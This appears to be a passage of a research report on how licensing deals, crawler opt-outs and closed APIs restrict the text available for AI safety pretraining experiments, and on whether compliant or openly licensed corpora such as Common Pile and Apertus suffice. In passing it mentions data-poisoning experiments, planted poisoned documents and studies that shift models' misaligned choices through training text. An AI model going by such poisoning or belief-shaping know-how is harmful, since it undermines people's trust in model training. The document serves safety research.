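News Corp's contract with Meta appears to be the largest licensing deal of 2026 with a published price. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of a small independent publisher, calls deals of this size outliers that the rest of the industry mistakes for a baseline.

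### Are the deals exclusive?

Lisa Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons accuse AI companies of "locking up data through exclusive agreements". In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), they argue that the emerging licensing market may benefit large developers and copyright owners "while shutting out everybody else". The table doesn't support the claim of exclusivity, since every seller in it has sold to more than one AI company. The contracts are secret, so some may reserve particular uses for one buyer, but none of the published accounts describes a deal that would stop a publisher from licensing its archive to a university.

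The price is the more serious obstacle. A publisher has little reason to pay its lawyers to negotiate a contract worth a few thousand dollars. A research group that wanted a broad sample of journalism would also need many such contracts. SPUR, the publishers' coalition, has over 80 members, but it doesn't license articles on their behalf, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*.

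Academic publishers are a partial exception. Wiley and Elsevier let subscribing universities mine their journal articles for non-commercial research. This permission is useful for searching or classifying papers, but it doesn't usually allow a group to train a language model on the articles and release it.

Investors also want publishers to charge. Reddit's shares fell 21% in a day in July 2026 after it announced no new data deals, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Yet licensing is a small business for most sellers. Wiley earned $49 million from AI in its 2026 financial year, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails 'breakout year'*. That is about 3% of its revenue. A cheap licence for non-profit safety research would cost Wiley little directly, but it probably worries that the text would leak to companies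 that would otherwise pay.

Publishers also have a good reason to charge companies. Journalism is expensive to produce, and people who read a chatbot's summary of an article may not visit the newspaper's site. Some of the money goes directly to writers. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI licence. Researchers who object to the prices can accept that writers deserve payment and still ask publishers to set prices according to how the text will be used, as publishers already do when they charge a school less than an advertiser for a photograph.

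### One licence against one training run

At two dollars an hour, the 20,000 processor-hours that Tice and colleagues needed for one training run would cost about $40,000.

| Annual fee | Amount | Training runs for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, from Google | $60 million | 1,500 |
| News Corp, from Meta | $50 million | 1,250 |
| The New York Times, from Amazon | $20 million | 500 |
| Reddit, with a 99% research discount | $600,000 | 15 |

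The last row is hypothetical and shows that, even with a very generous discount, the text would cost far more than the computing for a single experiment.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect. Google pays for a constant supply of new posts to use in a large commercial product, while a safety experiment might need only one old copy. Reddit has no public price for that. A research group might also decide that licensing one publisher's articles isn't worth the effort. A million articles of 1,000 tokens each add up to a billion tokens, or 0.2% of the 500 billion that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining. Unless the experiment is about journalism, the group can use other text.

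### Really Simple Licensing and pay-per-crawl

Paid crawling could avoid individual contracts, because a site can publish its price in machine-readable form. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is the best-known format for this. A site adds a line to its robots.txt that points to a licence file, which lists the permitted uses, the permitted users and the price. TechCrunch's *RSS co-creator launches new protocol for AI data licensing* (2025) lists Reddit, Quora and Yahoo among RSL's first backers.

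RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines payments per crawl, per training use and per answer, among others, as well as free licences. It also defines five classes of user: commercial, non-commercial, education, government and personal. The newspaper with the flood article could therefore let universities train for free and charge companies:

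```
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
  <permits type="user">non-commercial education</permits>
  <payment type="free"/>
</license>
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
  <permits type="user">commercial</permits>
  <payment type="crawl">
    <amount currency="USD">0.015</amount>
  </payment>
</license>
```

RSL lets a newspaper offer a free research licence, but it doesn't require or recommend one, and it has no separate class for research. If the newspaper lists only a commercial price, a university can't claim a discount.

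The second licence's price of one and a half cents per crawl is an example from the specification, not a market rate, but it shows how small prices add up. At that price, crawling the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot would have cost $32 million. If each page held 1,000 tokens, a safety group that wanted 500 billion tokens would pay $7.5 million for 500 million pages, nearly 190 times the computing cost of one run. It would pay several times more if it discarded most of the pages after crawling them, as the makers of filtered corpora do.

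Even free licences involve work. If the newspaper uses a licence server, a crawler must get a licence from the server before fetching a page, whatever the price. The owner can also demand usage reports, and a crawler that can't supply them has no licence. The crawler must check the terms again after 30 days unless the file sets another period. Unlike a doctoral student, a company can assign engineers to do this for millions of sites. Keller (2026) likewise says in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that licensing systems in general tend to favour organisations that can manage licences and payments.

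RSL's user classes fit shared corpora poorly. They depend on who is responsible for the automated use, not who benefits from the result. Hugging Face, a company, would probably count as commercial if it crawled pages for a free corpus that academics use. Common Crawl, a non-profit, could count as non-commercial even though companies download its files. A publisher that foresees this may refuse to offer a free non-commercial licence. RSL's list of uses also has no term for republishing text in a corpus, and permission to train doesn't include republishing. An owner who wants to allow it can point to a Creative Commons licence.

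When Cloudflare announced its pay-per-crawl service in July 2025, it said its servers would answer an unpaid request with a message giving the price, and that website owners could charge a crawler, block it or let it in for free. An owner could therefore exempt a university's crawler by name, but the service had no standard research rate. According to Keller, it was still in a private trial in January 2026.

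Paid crawling may also weaken the legal position of European researchers. The EU's research exception covers only text that researchers can lawfully access. If a publisher charges crawlers before sending them a page, it could argue that a university's crawler has no lawful access to the page unless the university has paid, even though anyone can read it in a browser.

### Text that companies have without buying it from publishers

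AI companies have other text that outsiders can't get. The existence of these sources is well documented, but many claims about their effect on models are inferences.

| Source | What is on record | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations | OpenAI and Anthropic may train on consumers' chats unless users switch this off | How much the chats improve a model, and at which stage |
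| Bought and scanned books | In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court found that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned them | How much other companies have scanned for training, and how much the books contribute |
| Commissioned expert data | Contractors such as Scale AI and Surge AI recruit specialists to write and grade examples for AI developers | How much of this work goes into pretraining |

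Researchers have small substitutes for some of this. The Allen Institute collected a million ChatGPT conversations for its WildChat dataset by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats. A university could also buy and scan books, and the ruling in the Anthropic case would help it defend the practice, but it couldn't share the scans freely.

These private sources probably matter less than the web for experiments that need a pretraining corpus. A team testing whether a filter keeps out dangerous biology doesn't need customers' chats. The chats matter more for studying what happens when people use a model, such as whether it flatters them or encourages a delusion. The company can look at millions of real cases, while outsiders usually have to invent prompts.

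### The end of free data from Twitter and Reddit

Social media provides the best measured case of researchers losing access to text. Twitter used to let academics collect about 10 million posts a month for free through its application programming interface (API), a service that lets a program request data directly. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it told researchers that free access would end. Prices for the new tiers started at $100 a month for 10,000 posts. The most basic plan for large customers cost $42,000 a month, about as much as the computing for one of Tice and colleagues' runs. Nieman Lab reported prices as high as $210,000.

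That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed researchers at the request of Reuters. It emailed its members, of whom there were more than 300, and several academic mailing lists. Dang, who wrote the Reuters story, reports answers from 167 academic and civil society researchers:

| What happened to the project | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | 30 |
| Stalled | 47 |
| Moved to another platform | 27 |
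| Still under way | 47 |

The first three rows add up to 104 affected projects. Most respondents who cancelled or paused their work blamed the API changes. One stalled project was about child safety. Some of the researchers who carried on expected trouble collecting new data. A majority also feared that the company, by then called X, would sue them, because it had sued a non-profit that published reports criticising it.

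The survey shows that many projects suffered, but not what share of the field they made up. People who had lost a project were more likely to answer, and nobody knows how many researchers received the email. The number of affected projects could easily be higher than 104. In April 2023 the Coalition had already warned that the changes would break more than 300 projects it knew of.

Publication counts provide a second measure, which doesn't depend on who answered an email. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year grew by a median of 25% until 2023, then fell by 13%. If it had grown by 25% again, the final year would have had about 44% more studies than it did. Some of the decline may have other causes, such as users leaving the platform or less research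 on the pandemic. But Murtfeldt and colleagues expect further falls, because much of the research published in 2024 probably used data from before the change.

Josephine Lukito, one of the survey's organisers, explains in CJR's *Q&A* (2023) that Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, stopped working properly without the API. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) describes a study that lost its access during data collection.

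Reddit ended free API access on the old terms later in 2023, and its decision is more clearly connected with AI than Twitter's. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company didn't need to give its valuable data to some of the largest companies for free. Twitter's motive is less certain, but a former employee told Reuters that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs after the takeover.

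The Coalition's survey was about X, so it doesn't measure what researchers lost at Reddit. They had relied on Pushshift, an archive that by 2019 held 651 million Reddit posts and 5.6 billion comments, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020). Old copies are still in use; *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026), for example, relies on one that ends in December 2022. That copy is recent enough for studying the pandemic but too old to show how people talk about AI today.

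### Have research programmes restored access?

Several platforms now offer data to approved researchers, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to open public data to qualified researchers who study risks to the EU. In *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers about these programmes, receiving 180 responses and interviewing 19 people. Most respondents who had applied had been rejected or had received no answer by the time of the survey. Some who gained access found the tools clumsy or the data unsuitable. The sample was self-selected, and some respondents gained access after the survey.

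Researchers with approved access can also miss much of what a platform's users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes a test in which artificial Instagram accounts recorded the posts a user would see. About half of the posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which Meta's programme for researchers excluded for much of the study.

These programmes were designed for studying a platform, so they would be of limited use for pretraining even if they worked well. Reddit's API terms, for example, prohibit training AI models on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. A research programme for pretraining would have to allow training and, ideally, let other groups use the same text. The social media programmes suggest that it would also need an independent body to decide on applications, since a platform has little incentive to help researchers who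 may criticise it.

### How far does the comparison hold for pretraining?

Licensing has probably affected pretraining research less so far than the Twitter case suggests. Studying political arguments on Twitter requires posts from Twitter, preferably recent ones, whereas a poisoning experiment can use almost any ordinary text. Twitter cut off nearly all of its free data at once, while websites have closed gradually and FineWeb is still available. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) recounts that Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete the datasets they already had. Publishers want Common Crawl to delete its archive, but they haven't made a similar demand of every university with a copy of C4.

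The comparison with Twitter is closer for experiments that need particular kinds of text, such as this year's news and forum posts about AI. A team that can no longer collect this text must, like the Twitter researchers, pay for it, work with old data or change its research question.

The delay that Murtfeldt and colleagues found is also likely to recur. Researchers can publish on old corpora for years, so a steady number of safety papers wouldn't prove that licensing has done no harm. The papers might still gradually stop covering recent text.

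No study has counted safety projects that researchers cancelled, delayed or changed because they couldn't license text. The Coalition could count cancelled Twitter projects because people had already planned them around free data. Few safety groups ever had access to News Corp's archive, so most of the projects its price rules out were probably never planned. Researchers could still ask the groups that pretrain models, in a survey, which experiments they considered and dropped, and whether they dropped them for lack of text, computing power or staff.

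## Are models trained only on permitted text good enough for safety research?

A group that can't buy licences can still train on text whose owners haven't objected. It can take an ordinary web corpus and remove the pages of sites that have opted out of AI crawling (retroactive compliance). Or it can follow a stricter rule and use only openly licensed text, which leaves much less to train on. Researchers have trained models under both rules and compared them with models trained on unrestricted text.

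### Measuring the compliance gap

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) at EPFL and ETH Zurich introduced the idea of a compliance gap and tried to measure it. They started with FineWeb-Edu and filtered out the pages of opted-out sites by the same rule as Apertus, based on robots.txt files from January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens.

The 50 sites that lost the most text included ten news outlets (including the BBC and The New York Times) that had supplied about 1 billion tokens in total, and nine medical sites (such as WebMD and Healthline) that had supplied about 10 billion. Yet the overall mix of topics hardly changed. News articles and pages on science and technology made up a slightly smaller share of the remaining text, and personal blogs a slightly larger one.

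The team measured the gap in two ways. The exact method is to train two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the compliant corpus, with everything else the same, which takes a full training run for each corpus. The second method needs less compute. It starts with one model trained only on compliant text, and the team finishes its training several times, once with compliant text alone and the other times with some of the opted-out text mixed back in. This only approximates the gap, because it measures what the opted-out text adds at the end of training.

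For the exact method, the team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on ten standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on all the text averaged 42.5%, and the model trained only on permitted text averaged 42.8%.

The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5% against the other model's 52.2%. Its average on the other nine tests was slightly lower, at 41.1% against 41.4%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

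Some of the tests were also too hard for models of this size. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing gives 20%, and the two models scored 20.8% and 20.2%. Such a test can't reveal a gap, because neither model can do it. Tests that both models could handle give better evidence. The compliant model scored slightly lower than the other on easy school science questions (69.1% versus 70.0%) and on questions about everyday physical tasks (71.0% versus 71.5%).

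### Why losing the newspapers made so little difference

Fan and colleagues then asked what would happen if smaller publishers followed the large ones. They excluded 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. A third model trained on what was left averaged 42.6%. It did no worse even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where newspapers ought to help most.

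One reason is that other sites copy news. The team searched both corpora for long passages identical to text from The New York Times. They found them in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and 0.267% of documents in the compliant one, even though the compliant corpus excluded the newspaper's own pages. One personal blog had reposted a whole article about a quantum computing laboratory. Similarly, if the local newspaper blocks every crawler, its flood article can stay in a compliant corpus because a blogger pasted it into a post and didn't use robots.txt to block crawlers.

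Some of the matches are harmless. Medical Xpress, a health news site that blocks crawlers, republishes press releases that are freely available elsewhere. One passage that matched a page on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". But the copied news articles do weaken the result, since the gap is small partly because the compliant corpus still contains text whose owners have objected. A rule that also removed the copies might produce a larger gap. Fan and colleagues consider robots.txt the most practical rule available, because nobody can check the origin of every document.

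### Where gaps did appear

On a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type, the compliant model was noticeably worse on two types: facts usually presented in tables and lists, and statements altered to mislead a language model. The team suggests that tables are common on scientific and medical pages, and that training on newspapers helps a model resist false claims, but it didn't test either explanation separately.

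The gap was clearest in medicine. Here the team used the method that takes less compute, adding opted-out pages on one subject at a time during the last part of training. They did this in one run of 100 billion tokens and another of 1.7 trillion. One test, PubMedQA, has questions about the findings of biomedical papers, and the other covers facts about public health and science.

| Test and length of training | Compliant text only | Medical pages added | News added | Maths and science added |
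|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens | 57.4 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| Health and science facts, 100 billion | 41.5 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Health and science facts, 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 45.6 |

Adding news shouldn't teach a model medicine, so the last two columns give a rough idea of the noise. In the short training run, the medical pages made no more difference than the other additions. In the long run, they added 1.6 and 2.4 points, more than any other addition. Perhaps a model has to know some medicine before learning more raises its score. If so, short experiments with small models will miss gaps in specialised subjects.

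The team also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%, while random guessing would score 25%. The compliant model probably had less knowledge of particular events, but neither model had much. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.4%.

The study's main limit is the size of its models. Larger models memorise more and learn faster, so they may learn more from a page that has little effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with size. They also couldn't test reasoning in mathematics and science, because their models were too weak at it. Their result is for January 2025, when fewer sites had opted out.

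### Apertus, a large compliant model

The Apertus project trained two much larger models under the same rule, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, each on 15 trillion tokens. Several people worked on both studies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the Apertus models with other fully open models, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and with open-weight models from Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). The scores below were measured before post-training. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

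| Model | Release | Language understanding, average of six tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Fully open | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fully open | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open-weight | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fully open | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Open-weight | 69.8 | 83.3 |

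The smaller Apertus model is about as good as its fully open rival and close to Llama. The larger one is comparable to its rivals on language understanding but scores much lower on MMLU, even against an OLMo model less than half its size. After post-training, both Apertus models were weak at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% and the smaller OLMo 2 scored 83.5%. Apertus did better on questions about the cultures of different countries, averaging 58.6% against 49.7%.

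It would be a mistake to read these differences as a compliance gap, because Apertus differs from the other models in many ways:

- About 40% of its pretraining text is in languages other than English, while OLMo 2 concentrates on English. This probably explains much of the difference on cultural questions, and it leaves less English text for subjects such as those in MMLU.
- Most of the rival models had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Apertus had not, and this kind of training is known to improve mathematics and coding.
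- The team trained Apertus with a method called Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens so that the model can't learn long passages by heart. It skipped about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion.
- A filter removed the 5% of documents it rated most toxic from parts of the web text, in nine languages.

The larger model may also have had problems of its own. It beat the smaller one by only 3.6 points on MMLU, while the larger Llama beat the smaller Llama by 12.5. Lost text could contribute to this small gap if large models benefit more from rare pages. But the team also writes that a tight schedule kept it from working out how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) should change with model size.

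Separating these causes would require a second Apertus, trained identically except that the opted-out pages were left in the corpus, and nobody has trained one. Apertus does show that a team can comply with opt-outs retroactively at full scale and get a useful model, at least by the standards of fully open models in 2025.

Some of these design choices matter more to safety researchers than the scores. Goldfish loss makes Apertus a poor subject for studying how models ordinarily memorise text. But the team also planted passages from old books in the corpus, repeating some of them up to 128 times, and added a small set of poisoned documents. It published both, so outside researchers know exactly what to look for in a 70-billion-parameter model.

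### How the Common Pile was built

Compliant web text is still mostly under copyright, so a group that publishes it takes the legal risks described earlier. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus meant to avoid those risks, with about 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources. Several organisations were behind the project, including EleutherAI, whose earlier corpus, the Pile, was no longer available from its main download site.

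This excludes text under the popular Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. The team also left out sources whose licence labels it didn't trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. They dropped OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, and a collection of YouTube transcripts for this reason. They also avoided text written by language models trained on unlicensed text, because the legal status of such output is unsettled.

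Finding open text on the web took manual work. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons notice. A notice often applies only to one photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 sites with the most text by hand and kept only those where everything was openly licensed. On YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original videos under an open licence and transcribed 470,000 hours of speech.

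Most of the 8 terabytes is computer code, much of it of little use for training. After filtering and deduplication, 1.8 terabytes remained, or roughly 460 billion tokens. More than a third of this is patents, so the team didn't use the sources in proportion to their size. It trained a small test model on each of the larger sources, then repeated the good ones up to six times and used only a quarter of the patents. This produced a training mixture of 1 trillion tokens.

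| Source | Share of the training mixture |
|---|---|
| Research papers (peS2o collection) | 27.4% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 13.5% |
| Computer code | 13.0% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister projects | 8.6% |
| Discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 6.1% |
| Patents | 4.1% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 3.7% |
| News | 0.04% |
| Everything else, including books, court rulings and parliamentary debates | 14.9% |

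The news comes from about 20 outlets that license their articles openly, including Global Voices, the Russian exile site Meduza and Iran's Tasnim News Agency. It totals about 60 million tokens before repetition.

### How good are the Comma models?

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on this mixture. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, which took two passes through the whole mixture. They compared each with models of the same size that other teams had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The averages below cover eleven tests, except in the third column, which leaves out the two on writing code. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how a description of an everyday scene continues.

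| Model | Average of eleven tests | Average without coding | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *1 trillion tokens* | | | |
| Comma | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| OpenLLaMA | 54.5 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| MPT | 54.3 | 59.7 | 77.6 |
| LLaMA | 53.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| *2 trillion tokens* | | | |
| Comma | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 58.8 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 51.6 | 58.0 | 73.4 |

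Comma matches or beats most of its rivals on the full average, though much of that result comes from the coding tests. Without them, the first Comma model is about a point behind the three rivals in the table. That is still a small gap for a model trained without ordinary newspapers or most of the web.

Comma is strong at exam-style knowledge, especially in science, but weak at everyday common sense. The two Comma models trail the rivals in the table by 9 to 15 points on HellaSwag and by 4 to 7 on PIQA, a test of how people do practical things. This is probably because personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which seem to matter most for HellaSwag, rarely carry an open licence.

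The comparison models all date from 2023 or 2024, and developers now train on far more text. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same eleven tests. The Common Pile is far too small for a training run of that length. Even the 2-trillion-token run used some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues expect that a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better.

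A smaller experiment compared the quality of the text while holding the length of training fixed. The team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. On seven tests of knowledge and common sense, the models averaged 43.7 with FineWeb, 40.8 with the Common Pile mixture and 39.6 with the old Pile. Most of FineWeb's lead over the Common Pile was again in everyday common sense. A researcher who switched from the Pile to openly licensed text would therefore do slightly better on average, although the Pile was still ahead on two of the tests, CommonsenseQA and PIQA.

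### Other openly licensed corpora

Common Corpus is nearly as large as the Common Pile but covers more languages, so it contains much less English. It lacks a full record of each document's licence, and it includes papers from OpenAlex. KL3M is stricter and excludes text under the Creative Commons licence that requires people to share altered versions on the same terms. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange both use that licence, so KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents. In the 28-billion-token experiment, models trained on Common Corpus and KL3M averaged 37.6 and 36.2 respectively. The tests were in English, which may have put Common Corpus at a disadvantage.

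Later releases have mostly extended the approach to other languages or smaller models. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) collects 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources, including some news and web pages. That is enough to train a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) includes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile. TinyComma is weaker than the original Comma models but needs much less compute to run.

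*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes how one person published 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and trained a series of small models on them, the largest with 349 million parameters, renting the computing power without outside funding. A corpus with a cut-off date also excludes some subjects completely. This one contains no text about language models, so nobody has to filter it out. But models this small probably can't answer the scenario questions that safety researchers would want to ask them.

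### What does a safety experiment need from its corpus?

A company choosing a corpus for a product wants the highest score, but a safety researcher usually wants to know what one change does, and trains two models that differ only in that change. If both models are bad at HellaSwag, the weakness affects both sides of the comparison. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size, but the team could still show that filtering kept biology out of them. A corpus that lowers scores by a point or two on average is good enough for that kind of experiment.

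A model must be competent enough to show the behaviour being studied. If it can't follow an everyday scene, it may misread a scenario about an AI assistant in an office, and its answers will then be mostly noise. Comma's weakness in everyday common sense is therefore more worrying for research on how models behave than for research on what they know.

For work on dangerous knowledge, the Common Pile may even be better than web text. When Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, their models learned too little medicine from ordinary FineWeb for the removal to matter. The Common Pile's main collection of research papers includes about 2.4 million on medicine and 1.5 million on biology, with some counted under both, and the Common Pile also has a separate set of articles from PubMed Central. The drawback of any corpus of papers and books is that it doesn't test the filter on messy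 web text.

A team can also combine the two kinds of permitted text, because a site that blocks crawlers may still have licensed its text openly. Fan and colleagues removed Stack Exchange, for example, but its users' posts are openly licensed and make up 13.5% of the Common Pile mixture. They also removed BioMed Central, which publishes open-access journals whose articles are available through PubMed Central. Adding openly licensed papers to a compliant web corpus might close part of the medical gap, but the team would have to decide whether an open licence outweighs a robots.txt file that blocks AI crawlers.

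The Common Pile's small size is a practical difficulty. The *Deep Ignorance* team pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, slightly more than the whole filtered Common Pile, patents included. A comparable run on the Common Pile would have to repeat the best sources several times. Repetition does little harm to test scores, but it complicates experiments that depend on how often a model sees each document. For example, if a poisoning study mixed 250 harmful documents into a source and the model saw that source six times, the study would be testing 1,500 exposures.

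### Would results on permitted text carry over?

Comparing two models cancels out their shared weaknesses only if those weaknesses don't alter the effect of the change being tested. Suppose a team removes all text about AI from a corpus and measures how the model's choices shift when it plays an AI system. In an ordinary web corpus, that text includes news stories about chatbots that went wrong, forum arguments and reviews of science-fiction films, whereas in the Common Pile it must come largely from research papers, encyclopedia articles and technical discussions. Even a flawless experiment could therefore give a result that is correct for the Common Pile but wrong for the models people use.

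The two kinds of permitted corpus contain very different amounts of news. After the opt-outs of January 2025, the 1,158 news publishers on Fan and colleagues' list still supplied about 4% of the compliant FineWeb-Edu, while news makes up 0.04% of the Common Pile mixture. The Common Pile has plenty of discussion between ordinary people, but most of it is about programming and none of it is from Reddit.

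The sites that remain in a compliant web corpus aren't a random selection. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at about 15,000 sites whose audiences' political leanings other researchers had estimated from the links that registered American voters shared on Twitter. Of the sites that Democrats and Republicans shared in fairly similar numbers, 18.5% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of the most partisan sites on either side. The pattern was similar for CCBot, although in September 2022 about 3% of each group had blocked it.

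Strongly partisan sites supplied 27.7% of FineWeb's text in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the rise. They suggest that developers could correct for it by sampling more from the kinds of site that have become scarce. This works only while enough of those sites remain open.

The idea that such differences would change the result of a safety experiment is an inference that has not yet been tested. The compliance-gap study tested models on facts, common sense and memorisation, but not on how they behave when playing an AI assistant. There is also some evidence against the inference. Removing the news publishers made almost no difference to a model's factual knowledge, because the same facts appeared elsewhere, and ideas about AI may be just as widespread. Wikipedia alone has long plot summaries of films about murderous computers. Tice and colleagues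 also changed their models' choices considerably with synthetic documents that made up only about 1% of the training text, so even a small amount of discussion may have a large effect.

An experiment could settle this. A team would take three corpora of equal size: an unrestricted web corpus from an older crawl, the same corpus without the opted-out sites, and the Common Pile mixture. It would train two models on each, one with the text about AI left in and one with it filtered out. All six models would go through the same post-training and answer the same questions. The team would then compare how much filtering lowers the share of misaligned choices for each corpus, regardless of the models' general scores.

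If the drop were much smaller with the Common Pile, the team would still have to find out why, since it differs from the web in many ways. The team could add news articles and forum posts about AI to the Common Pile and train another pair of models. If that restored the effect, the cause would be the missing discussion of AI, and if not, the model's weak common sense would be a more likely explanation.

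The first six models would cost roughly $240,000, at about $40,000 for each run of the size that Tice and colleagues used. The team would also need repeat runs to know how much of any difference is due to chance. It could save money by adding the text only at the end of training, as in the cheaper way of measuring the compliance gap. But late training may affect a narrower range of behaviour than early training, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

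Before training any models, the team could sensibly search all three corpora for the terms Tice and colleagues used as a filter, and count how much text about AI each corpus contains and how much of that text comes from news, forums, fiction and research papers. If the compliant web corpus had nearly the same mixture as the unrestricted one, there would be little reason to run that part of the experiment.

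## Can synthetic text replace lost web text?

Developers already train on large amounts of synthetic text, which a language model has written or rewritten. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus from the chip company Nvidia in which 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. A group that is short of permitted text can cheaply generate more. But generation can't supply the news and forum posts that sites are closing off, and generated text reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it, which matters more in safety research than elsewhere.

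### Rephrasing, textbooks and made-to-order documents

Much of the synthetic text in pretraining corpora is rephrased web text. Nvidia's team used Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, to rewrite pages from Common Crawl. The model turned badly written pages into passages in the style of Wikipedia. From well-written pages it also made question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, passages of pure facts and lists of key points. The team split long pages first because the model left out details when it rewrote too much at once. From 451 billion tokens of good text, the model produced about 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens. One aim was to avoid repeating the same good pages many times in training, since a model gains less from each repetition after about four passes.

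Textbook generation starts from a topic instead of an existing web page. Hugging Face built its Cosmopedia corpus by prompting Mixtral, an open-weight model, to write 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. The facts come from the generator's parameters, so the text repeats the generator's mistakes and leaves out whatever it never learned.

Researchers can also generate documents for a single experiment, as Tice and colleagues did with their stories about AI, but such documents supplement a corpus rather than replace it.

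Synthetic text depends on human text. The models that generate it were trained on human writing, rephrasing requires an original page, and prompts for synthetic textbooks usually take their topics from the web. A model can turn a newspaper's article about a flood into questions and answers if Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, has collected it. Without the article, the model can still write a believable report of a flood, but it has no way to identify which streets were under water.

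### What share of a corpus can be synthetic?

In the largest comparison of synthetic and web text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary Common Crawl text with rephrased pages, generated textbooks and mixtures of these, and measured how well each model predicted human writing that wasn't in its training data.

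Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Mixtures of synthetic and web text did best. A model trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text could predict text as accurately as one trained only on web text, with a fifth to a tenth of the training, at least in long runs. Textbooks helped when they made up one third of the mixture and training had passed about 20 billion tokens, but hurt when they made up two thirds. Larger models tolerated synthetic text less well. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter would also have done.

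In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) started from pages that had already passed a strict quality filter. They had a small model rewrite the pages in four formats and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The scores are averages of twelve tests and are low because the models are small, so only the differences between scores matter.

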